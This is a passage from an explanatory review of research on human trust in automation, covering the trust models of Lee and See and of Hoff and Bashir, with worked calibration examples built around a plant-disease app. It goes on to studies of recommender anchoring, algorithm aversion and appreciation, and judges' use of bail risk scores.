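An operator who misses a failure or follows a wrong instruction may not have trusted the machine too much. In Skitka's first experiment, users relied too much on an aid even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but users put both figures at about 81% or 82% on average.

It is unclear how participants' individual estimates of the aid's reliability related to their errors. Skitka writes that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the labels in her table of correlations imply the opposite. Two other beliefs were more clearly linked to errors. Participants made more errors if they thought that following the aid improved their accuracy, or that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map. Feeling relieved of responsibility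 had a correlation of 0.66 with following wrong instructions. However, participants answered these questions after the task, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

Parasuraman later worked with Dietrich Manzey on *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which explained much of the problem by attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything and tends to neglect a task that a machine already performs. On this view, complacency appears mainly when other work competes with monitoring. This agrees with the 1993 experiment, in which people who only had to monitor did it well. It also helps explain why experts make these errors and why instructions to be careful often fail, since neither expertise nor good intentions give a person more attention.

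Other evidence fits this account less well. If Skitka's participants had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than participants without the aid, but they did not. The unaided group had the same tasks and missed almost nothing, so the work did not make detection impossible. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a quiet watch in good visibility, and the manual for their autopilot warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor it. Over-trust explains their case better than overload does, especially since their testimony suggested that they thought the GPS superior to their other instruments.

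Neville Moray, who had run the milk plant experiments with Muir, made the more basic objection that a missed failure does not prove complacency. He argued that even someone who checks a machine as often as she should will miss some failures. To call her complacent, a researcher must work out the best rate of checking and show that she checked less often.

A simplified example shows how such a rate could be calculated. Suppose a machine develops a fault once in 100 hours on average, each check takes the operator 1 unit of effort, and each hour that a fault goes unnoticed does harm equivalent to 50 units. If she checks every *T* hours, the checks take 1/*T* units per hour. A fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, which adds 0.01 × 50 × *T*/2, or *T*/4, units per hour. The total, 1/*T* + *T*/4, is lowest when *T* is 2, so she should check every two hours.

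If the machine becomes four times as reliable, the second cost falls to *T*/16 and the best interval rises to four hours. A fault will then last two hours on average before she sees it, up from one. An investigator might call her complacent after a fault, although she checked as often as she should have. The charge would be fair if she checked only every eight hours. The 1993 experiment measured how many failures participants detected, which does not show how often they looked or should have looked.

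Attempts to identify complacent people by questionnaire have had similar problems. Singh and colleagues (1993) gave participants a scale meant to measure their tendency to become complacent about automation. Lee and See report that participants with high scores detected more of the automation's failures than those with low scores, the opposite of what the scale should predict. A favourable attitude to automation in general is evidently a poor guide to how closely someone will monitor a particular machine.

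## Two models of how trust forms: Lee and See, 2004, and Hoff and Bashir, 2015

By the early 2000s, research on trust in automation had produced findings that seemed to conflict. For example, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught more failures than people who scored low. Lee and See wrote their 2004 review to reconcile these findings, and also drew on research about trust between people in couples, companies and markets. Their model describes what good trust in a machine would be like. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed newer experiments to explain why trust varies so much between people and situations.

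### From belief to reliance

Earlier writers had defined trust in different ways. The psychologist Julian Rotter defined it as an expectation that someone will keep their word. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who studied organisations, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and others as the state of vulnerability itself. Lee and See sorted these definitions with a framework by the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which shape behaviour. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

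A vegetable grower uses a phone app that identifies plant diseases from leaf photographs and recommends a treatment. She believes the app has been right about most of her tomato plants. That belief makes her comfortable depending on it, and this attitude is her trust. She then intends to use the app on her beans, and she relies on it when she sprays them as it recommends.

In Lee and See's model, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence, the effort of using the system, and the wish to explore how it behaves affect whether trust leads to an intention to rely on the system. Lack of time and mistakes in setting the system up can then keep a person from acting on that intention. If the grower's phone has no signal in the field, she will judge the leaf herself, although she trusts the app as much as before.

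Separating these steps also makes the theory testable. If trust meant relying on a machine, the claim that people rely on machines they trust would be true by definition.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe a rival definition by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, who treated trust as the reliability a person predicts for a system in a given situation. This prediction is easy to compare with the system's record, but in Lee and See's terms it is a belief, which comes before trust. Under either definition, the prediction alone doesn't determine what the person will do. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that it has meaning only when compared with some standard, such as how well the person would do without the machine.

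### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust in it on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the points where the two match. Over-trust lies above the line and distrust below it. Their labels link over-trust to misuse and distrust to disuse, but these links are tendencies, because trust guides reliance without determining it.

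The graph needs trust and capability on the same scale, and Lee and See do not specify one. A simple choice is to express trust as the percentage of diagnoses that a grower expects the app to get right. The table compares two growers who use the same app on three crops.

| | Tomatoes | Beans | Squash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App's accuracy | 95% | 75% | 55% | 75% |
| Accuracy the first grower expects | 80% | 75% | 70% | 75% |
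| Accuracy the second grower expects | 75% | 55% | 35% | 55% |

The first grower is right about the app on average, but her resolution is poor because her expectations vary by only 10 points across the crops, while the app's accuracy varies by 40. The second grower's resolution is good because her expectations also vary by 40 points, but each expectation is 20 points too low.

Suppose each grower would be right 65% of the time without the app, whatever the crop. Each photographs equal numbers of leaves from the three crops and follows the app only where she expects it to do better than she would. The first follows it on all three crops and gets 75% right. The second follows it only on tomatoes and also gets 75% right, the average of 95%, 65% and 65%. Following it on tomatoes and beans would be best, at 78%. The first grower falls short because she over-trusts the app on squash, and the second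 because she under-trusts it on beans. Encouraging both to trust the app more could help the second but would not help the first.

Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. If the app identifies diseases accurately but often recommends the wrong dose of fungicide, a grower whose trust has high functional specificity accepts the diagnosis and looks up the dose elsewhere.

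Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations. If raindrops on a leaf make the app less accurate, the grower's trust should fall on wet mornings and recover by a dry afternoon. If her trust has low temporal specificity, it changes slowly, and she may still be rejecting the app's advice after the leaves have dried.

As with Gao and Lee's equation, adjusting trust quickly risks reacting to chance, since an app that is right 75% of the time will get both diagnoses wrong in about one pair out of 16. Rain, by contrast, gives the grower a reason to expect errors before she sees any.

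### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that can support trust into performance, process and purpose. These correspond roughly to Muir's predictability, dependability and faith. Performance is what the system does, including its past accuracy. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as the designers intended.

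For the grower, performance is the app's record on her own plants. Its process might be to compare her photograph with thousands of labelled ones, in which case a blurred picture may lead to a wrong diagnosis. Its purpose may be to diagnose greenhouse tomatoes or to sell fungicide.

Purpose is an awkward idea to apply to machines because, between people, this kind of trust depends on loyalty and goodwill, which an app does not have. Lee and See argue that a machine still embodies its designers' intentions. The grower can sensibly ask whether the app's makers would gain from an unnecessary spray, but she cannot learn this from the app's record of naming diseases correctly.

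People can also infer one kind of information from another. A grower who knows that the app was designed for greenhouse tomatoes can expect trouble with outdoor squash before she has seen any errors, which she could not predict from its good record on tomatoes alone. Research on human relationships suggests that trust is more stable when it has several bases rather than one. But stable trust can be wrong, and a grower with three good reasons to trust the app may be slow to notice that an update has made it worse.

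Some evidence supports the division. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in ratings of performance than in ratings of process or purpose, while the presence of a fault affected ratings of process most. When Balfe, Sharples and Wilson analysed trust in a real-world automation system in *Understanding Is Key* (2018), they singled out understanding, which belongs to process. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) uses the three bases as the dimensions of a questionnaire.

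An accurate system may use a method too complicated for its users to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system could sometimes give better results, because people would rely on it more appropriately. Suppose a grower is right 65% of the time on her own. If she has an app that is 90% accurate but so hard to understand that she follows it in only half of her cases, chosen arbitrarily, she gets 77.5% right. If she always follows a simpler app that is 80% accurate, she gets 80% right.

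### Reasoning, categories and feelings

Lee and See describe three routes by which people turn this information into trust. In the analytic route, a person weighs the evidence about the system and the costs of being wrong. In the analogical route, she places the system in a familiar category or relies on what someone else says about it. In the affective route, she responds emotionally when the system meets or violates her expectations. Lee and See argue that feelings affect reasoning more than the reverse.

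Part of their case comes from a gambling experiment by Bechara and colleagues. Healthy participants showed a skin response, a sign of emotion, before risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could say that the choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex responded to immediate prospects and did much worse, although they could still reason. This is good evidence that feelings help people choose, but the experiment did not involve trust in machines, so the claim that feelings dominate such trust is an extrapolation.

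The review also cites Bliss and colleagues, who found that false alarms tended to slow people's responses to warnings, and that gossip understating the rate of false alarms counteracted this. The gossip worked through the analogical route. The review also reports that appearance affects trust. A formal photograph of the author increased readers' trust in a research article, and an informal one reduced it. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, which can make advice easier to use but don't show that it is right.

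Each route can mislead the grower. She may reason carefully from her tomato results and apply the conclusion to squash. She may assume an app is accurate because it comes from a university, or lose confidence in a good one after one embarrassing mistake.

### The feedback loop

In Lee and See's model, trust affects whether a person relies on a system, relying on it lets her see how it performs, and what she sees changes her trust. Someone who stops using a system may therefore stop learning how it performs.

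Small initial differences in trust can grow this way. Suppose two growers will use the app on beans, where it is right 75% of the time, only if their trust is above 65 out of 100. One starts at 68 and the other at 62. If the first closes a quarter of the gap between her trust and the app's accuracy each month, as in Gao and Lee's equation, she reaches about 73 after four months. The second never opens the app and stays at 62. The difference between them grows from 6 points to 11, although both acted sensibly on what they believed.

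Recommenders fall between the radar system, which a controller can watch without accepting its output, and the photocopier's sorter, which people can judge only by using it. The user always sees the advice but does not always find out whether it was right. Someone who rejects a weather forecast still sees whether it rains, but after rejecting a film recommendation she never learns whether she would have enjoyed the film.

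The loop can also sustain over-trust. If the grower sprays her beans for a disease they do not have and they stay healthy, she may count the wrong diagnosis as a success.

First impressions can have lasting effects too. In a study by Fox and Boehm-Davis that Lee and See review, people who started with an unreliable system trusted and relied on it less even after it had improved. Other researchers' estimates of the reliability level below which trust falls quickly range from 60% to 90%. Lee and See conclude that no single figure exists, because the effect of failures also depends on when they happen, how serious their consequences are and what the person expected.

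### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir reviewed experiments from January 2002 to June 2013. They included a paper only if people had used an automated system to achieve a goal and the researchers had measured the relationship between another variable and either trust or a trust-related behaviour. They found 101 such papers, containing 127 eligible studies.

These criteria allowed studies that measured behaviour instead of trust, so some of the evidence may concern reliance, which Lee and See had carefully distinguished from trust. Hoff and Bashir also sorted the findings into a model without calculating average effects. Their model therefore shows what can influence trust, but not by how much.

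Hoff and Bashir divided the sources of variation in trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Learned trust has two parts, one formed before using the system and one formed during use. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), a paper on AI assistants for programmers, traces the three-part division to Marsh and Dibben.

| Layer | What it is | Main factors |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system | Culture, age, gender, personality |
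| Situational | Trust that varies with the circumstances of use | Type and complexity of the system, the task, workload, perceived risks and benefits, self-confidence, mood |
| Initial learned | Trust from what a person knows before using the system | Reputation, experience with similar systems, technical knowledge |
| Dynamic learned | Trust that changes while the person uses the system | The system's performance, and design features that affect how the person perceives it |

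*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists several findings on disposition. People in Mexico were more likely than people in the United States to trust automated decision aids, and extroverts were more likely to trust than neurotic people. Older adults tended to have better calibrated trust, and a picture of a human expert in the interface was less likely to sway them. Of these findings, only the one about older adults concerns how well trust matches capability. The difference in average trust between Mexico and the United States does not show which country is closer to the right level.

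*Trust Calibration in IDEs* uses a simplified version of the model to show that the layers also operate in sequence. Disposition, situation and prior knowledge set a person's first strategy for relying on the system. That strategy affects how well the work goes, and the results change her dynamic learned trust, which changes how she relies on the system next. The last of the four rows therefore contains Lee and See's feedback loop.

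Hoff and Bashir also identified conditions that affect how strongly trust predicts reliance. Lee and See had expected this link to matter most when a system is complex and imperfect, circumstances change unexpectedly, and nobody can evaluate every option. The link weakens when something other than trust determines whether people rely on the system. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) gives the example of an operator with a very high workload, who is likely to rely on an automated assistant even if she does not trust it. An employer's rule that staff must follow a system has a similar effect. Trust also matters less when a person can quickly verify each recommendation.

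### One grower and one app

Suppose a grower installs the plant disease app for her beans. It is right about beans 75% of the time, so her trust is calibrated if she expects 75%.

At first, her guess depends on her disposition. If she generally expects machines to work, she may guess 85% for any app of this kind, and if she is wary of them she may guess 60%. She has no information about this app yet, so her guess could be correct only by luck.

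The situation may then raise or lower her trust. On a calm day when she doubts her own judgment, the app may seem more dependable than it is. If the wrong spray could ruin her whole crop, the risk may make her trust the app less. That risk is a good reason to demand a higher probability before she acts, as in the earlier examples of unequal harms. But it doesn't affect how often the app is right, so she makes an interpretation error if the risk leads her to lower her estimate of the app's accuracy.

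Prior knowledge is better evidence, but it can still concern a different task. A neighbour who grows tomatoes tells her that the app is nearly always right. He is right about tomatoes, but his report leads her to expect 95% accuracy on beans. A neighbour who grows squash would have led her to expect about 55%.

Her own experience should correct these errors, but it starts with a small sample. If the app's errors are independent, the chance that its first five diagnoses of her beans are all correct is 0.75⁵, or 24%. The chance that at least two of the first three are wrong is 16%. So among many growers with the same app and crop, about one in four will start with a perfect record and about one in six with a very poor one. Those who start badly are more likely to stop using the app, and the feedback loop keeps them from finding out that they were unlucky.

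### Seen errors and explained errors

People may also judge an automated aid's errors more harshly than its error rate justifies. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, investigated this in three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students used an automated aid to help them decide whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. Those with little experience of the aid expected it to be reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

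An explanation of why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve the extra trust. An explanation can be useful if it improves resolution. Someone who learns that shadows can look like soldiers should trust the aid less in photographs with shadows and can trust it more in those without. But the explanation does not make the aid more accurate overall, so trusting it more in every photograph is a mistake unless the person had trusted it too little before. Lee and See recommend giving users this kind of information about process, but in these studies it could make calibration worse.

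Earlier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, which used the same kind of task, suggested that the timing of advice affects the direction of errors. Participants saw about 200 slides for three quarters of a second each. In one experiment, they saw the aid's answer before giving their own. The aid was right in 60%, 75% or 90% of cases, depending on the group. Participants' error, calculated using signal detection theory, was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, at every level of reliability. The researchers interpreted this as more misuse than disuse.

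In other experiments, participants saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Of those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. When participants in one experiment explained their choice, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves, while most gave other reasons.

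Besides timing, the experiments differed in what they asked participants to do. One recorded a separate answer for each slide, while the other asked for a single choice between the participant's complete record and the aid's, which may involve pride as well as judgement. The gap between 0.27 and 0.13 is weak evidence of misuse, because even someone who gives an aid exactly the right weight will tend to do worse when it is wrong, and some photographs may be hard for both the person and the aid. The choice of whose answers to stake is better evidence, since participants who knew that the aid had done much better gave up money by refusing it.

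### How large the influences are

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) estimated the size of such influences by combining 164 comparisons between pairs of groups or conditions from 30 studies. The average effect was *g* = +0.48. The statistic *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If trust ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of +0.48 would be a difference of about 10 points.

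Schaefer and colleagues also combined 63 correlations from 16 studies and reported separate results for factors in the person and factors in the machine.

| Factors | Average effect (*g*) | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| In the person | +0.49 | +0.16 |
| In the machine | +0.53 | +0.41 |
| In the environment | Too few results to calculate | Too few results to calculate |

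The person's characteristics had nearly as much effect as the machine's in the comparisons column, but much less in the correlations column. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is about 3% for the person and 17% for the machine. The columns may differ because researchers can choose strongly contrasting groups or conditions for a comparison, while a correlation reflects whatever differences exist in the sample.

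An earlier analysis of 29 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, is consistent with the correlations. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, the meta-analysis linked trust most closely to the robot and its performance.

The result for the machine is encouraging for calibration, since how well a machine works ought to influence trust. But the effect of +0.48 measures only a change in trust, so an increase in trust counts as positive whether the system is good or poor. The average also combines very different factors, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of any one of them. The analysis is least informative about the situational layer, much of which consists of environmental factors.

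### What the two models leave unexplained

Both models treat reliance as the outcome that trust helps to explain, and *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes Hoff and Bashir's model as an update and extension of Lee and See's. The two models still have different uses. If one grower expects the app to be right 90% of the time and another expects 60%, Hoff and Bashir's layers help explain the difference. Deciding which grower is mistaken requires Lee and See's comparison of trust with what the app can do.

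Together, the models imply that much of the variation in trust is error. A system has one level of accuracy for a given task, so two people who expect different levels cannot both be calibrated. Unlike the system's past performance, a user's personality and mood carry no information about the system.

Lee and See report that people with a strong tendency to trust others were better at predicting who was trustworthy. They suggest, as an idea for further study, that such people may also be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. This would help explain the odd result with the complacency scale.

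Lee and See's model shows which factors influence trust, but not how strongly. It therefore cannot predict, for example, whether a system's good record will outweigh a user's bad feeling about it. The layers in Hoff and Bashir's model have unclear boundaries. Self-confidence is partly a lasting trait, but it also changes with the task and with experience of the system. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak and colleagues (2017) add that earlier models, including these two, only hint at whether trust depends on the field in which people use a technology. A person might trust automation in a car differently from automation in medicine, even if both were equally reliable.

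Later experiments have tracked how trust changes from moment to moment. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. Over 40 trials, the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

This asymmetry could distort trust considerably. Suppose each success raises a person's trust by 1 point and each failure lowers it by 3. After 100 recommendations, her trust will have risen by 20 points if the system is right 80% of the time, but fallen by 20 if it is right 70% of the time. Real changes in trust are unlikely to be so regular. A stronger reaction to failure is also reasonable in someone who expects success, because she learns more from a failure than from a success.

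In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) tracked participants' trust during automated drives in a simulator. Trust fell after a malfunction and then recovered. In a second study, trust did not fall when the experimenters had made the system more transparent to participants beforehand. Perhaps these participants had already allowed for malfunctions, so their steady trust was justified. But they may also have excused a real defect because they understood it, like the students who trusted an unreliable aid after an explanation. We cannot tell which happened by measuring trust without also knowing the system's true capability.

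Kraus later combined and extended the two models. *More Than a Feeling* describes the layers of this framework as a general propensity to trust automation, initial learned trust and dynamic learned trust. Situational trust is no longer a separate layer. This arrangement follows the order in which trust develops and removes the need to decide whether a factor such as self-confidence belongs to the person or the situation.

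Both models mainly describe one person and one system, but people often have several sources of advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants do an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what the participants believed was another person. Participants often failed to use good advice from either. A theory of trust in one adviser does not explain how people choose when two advisers disagree, or why they might ignore both.

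In teams, colleagues also influence one another's trust. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee question the usual assumption that trust within a team converges over time, because the studies behind it typically lasted only hours or days. On longer missions, such as deep space exploration, small early differences might instead lead to very different levels of trust. This would resemble the case of the two growers who began 6 points apart, except that each team member could also sway the others.

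## Product recommendations, forecasts and risk scores: when people follow and when they refuse

In Lee and See's feedback loop, people adjust their trust in a system after seeing how its advice turns out. Online recommenders can disturb this loop because a displayed prediction may change how people judge the thing it predicted.

### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Film and television services ask customers to rate what they have watched, use the ratings to predict how much they will like other titles, and often display each prediction as a number of stars. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked users to rate films they had already rated. Users who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When users saw a prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to shift toward the prediction.

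Those users had seen the films some time before, so they may have relied on the number where their memory was incomplete. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested people who had just watched the programme. Their earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the figures. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. All but a control group saw a rating of 1.5 or 4.5, which the experimenters had chosen but presented as a personal prediction. Some participants also read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

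| Prediction | Average rating after "4.5" | Average rating after "1.5" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary, after the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Tentative, before the episode | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The control group gave an average rating of 3.22. The experimenters assigned the predictions at random, so people who saw a prediction of 4.5 had no better reason to like the episode than people who saw 1.5. The effect was about as large when people saw the prediction after the episode, so the prediction probably affects how they turn their experience into a rating, and need not change how much they enjoy the programme.

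The tentative prediction had no statistically clear effect. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction influences people partly because they think the system is reliable. This first experiment supports that only weakly, because each group had only about 30 people. The difference between the gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 is about 1.3 times its standard error, which could easily happen by chance.

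In a second experiment, with 197 people, a real recommender predicted each person's rating of a programme they had not seen. Some saw the true prediction, while others saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 points. Compared with the true prediction, the raised one increased viewers' ratings by 0.27 points on average and the lowered one reduced them by 0.25, about a sixth of the distortion in each case. According to the 2013 article, which also covers an experiment with jokes, the effect grows in proportion to the distortion.

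Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the service shows her a prediction of 4.5 and she gives it 3.25. The service records an error of 1.25 points when the real error was 1.5, so its predictions look more accurate than they are. It then uses the 3.25 as evidence of her taste and of what similar viewers will like. Cosley and colleagues warned that opinions influenced in this way may be less useful for making recommendations to others. A seller who can raise the displayed prediction could also use this effect to get higher ratings from real customers.

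The same distortion affects the viewer's trust. She may judge the recommender by comparing its predictions with her own ratings, but those ratings have already shifted towards the predictions.

### Inferior products, and what experience corrects

In five experiments reported in *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani (2019) found that consumers accepted an algorithm's product recommendations even when the products were inferior, because they believed that algorithms knew more about the field. This is over-reliance if the product is inferior by the consumer's own standards. It is a clearer error than a shifted rating, since only the viewer can say how much they enjoyed a comedy. Banker and Khetani add that consumers who accept such recommendations help to spread a system's biases to other users.

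Experience with bad recommendations should reduce this kind of trust, but how much depends on how strongly people react to errors. Pelta, Verdegay and colleagues (2020) explored this in *Trust dynamics and user attitudes on recommendation errors*, using a simulation with no human participants. In one version, 100 simulated users repeatedly decide whether to visit a bar that is comfortable for up to 60 people. A recommender advises 60 randomly chosen users to go and the other 40 to stay at home. Each user's trust is the probability that she follows the advice. Otherwise she does the opposite. Good advice adds 0.05 to her trust, and bad advice subtracts some multiple of 0.05.

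When the loss was at most 1.4 times the gain, all users came to trust the recommender completely in every run of the simulation. This happened in 60% of the runs when the loss was 1.5 times the gain, and in none within 5,000 rounds when it was above 1.6 times. When the loss was twice the gain, average trust was almost always below 0.3, so users rejected about 70% of the advice.

Simple arithmetic seems to explain the turning point. In most rounds fewer than 60 users turn up, so the recommender is right for the 60% of users it tells to go and wrong for the 40% it tells to stay at home. Average trust then rises if the loss of trust after bad advice is less than 1.5 times the gain after good advice (0.6 × gain > 0.4 × loss). Users who differ only in how they react to errors can therefore reach full trust or settle below 0.3, although the advice is right about 60% of the time for all of them.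 Real people presumably learn in less mechanical ways, but the example shows that long experience need not produce calibrated trust.

### Refusing a forecast after seeing it fail

People can check forecasts against outcomes, which makes under-trust easier to identify. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a long record of statistical formulas outperforming human forecasters. In one analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour, the formulas did 10% better on average. Yet people often choose the human forecaster.

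Their first study had 361 participants, who acted as admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how real students had performed relative to their classmates, as a percentile, from information in the students' applications. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kind of data. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

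Every participant then chose whether to be paid based on her own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within five percentiles of the true value earned a dollar.

Across five studies with about 2,400 participants, people who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The result was the same in one study where the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own work cannot be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may hesitate to use a navigation app again after it picks a slow route, even though she dismisses the same mistake when she makes it herself.

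Some loss of confidence is reasonable when someone has seen only the model's errors, since she doesn't know whether her own would be worse. Refusal is much harder to defend when participants saw both sets of results and saw that the model had done better. They also had little information that the model lacked.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, report what looks like the opposite result. Lay participants followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Across six experiments, participants made numerical estimates about a picture and forecast how popular songs would be and whether people would be attracted to each other.

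Differences in study design could reconcile these results. Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether participants had seen the model make errors, while Logg and colleagues varied the supposed source of the advice. Logg and colleagues complain in a footnote that other researchers cite an influential paper on seeing an algorithm err as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. People may well start with more confidence in an algorithm than in a stranger, then lose it when they see mistakes. Students in Dzindolet's study likewise expected their aid to be reliable until they saw it fail.

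The preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues had participants choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as most of Dietvorst's participants had to do. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The field of use may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that huge numbers of people use algorithms for navigation and dating but resist them for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. Subjectivity alone can't explain this resistance, since Logg's participants preferred an algorithm's advice even about romantic attraction. The medical evidence is also less one-sided than researchers first thought. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study by Longoni and colleagues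 and found that patients preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. Choosing a human over an equally accurate machine doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is not algorithm aversion.

Following an algorithm more than a person does not show over-trust either. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and an algorithm's have one of 10. Neither's forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The table shows the result of averaging the two forecasts with different weights.

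| Weight on the algorithm's forecast | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 |
| 30% | 14.3 |
| 50% | 11.2 |
| 80% | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 |

If a forecaster would give a human adviser's forecast a weight of 30% and gives an algorithm's 50%, she prefers the algorithm. But she still relies on it too little when she would do better to adopt its forecast outright. To tell whether people trust advice too much, a researcher has to compare the weight they give it with the best weight, as well as with the weight they give another adviser.

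### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Unlike students in a forecasting experiment, who work from the same data as the model, officials who use risk scores often know things the score leaves out, so they may be right to override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this on 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the US mid-Atlantic region. The judges had to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores and recommended release or detention. The judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and overrode 12% of its recommendations to release.

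Simply counting misconduct would be unfair to some of these judges. A judge who thinks detention is very harmful will release more people, and more of them may then miss court, even if she agrees with the algorithm about who is risky. Her higher release rate reflects her view of detention, not under-trust of the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

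Some of those 80 would be people whom the judge had detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers therefore compared judges, who each saw a similar mix of defendants because the court assigned cases almost at random. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released everyone below that score.

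By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. At their existing release rates, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For nearly 70% of the judges, the overrides were no better than random choices. The result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges were pursuing a different goal.

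Strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. They differed in how they used other information. The weak judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. In a survey, the strong judges gave more importance than the weak judges to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race.

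These findings make a strong case against most of the overrides, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, so they don't show which judges should stop overriding. The strong judges were similar to the rest in years of experience and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### Following a recommendation without trusting it more

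Judges' compliance can also change for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the recommendations changed decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed one has some protection if the defendant later commits a crime.

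Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct had barely changed. Their trust in the algorithm is unlikely to have risen and fallen with the election, but a researcher who measured trust by compliance would have concluded that it did.

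### Child-welfare staff and the faulty scores

Officials did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for most reports, based on the predicted chance that the child would be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the system marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

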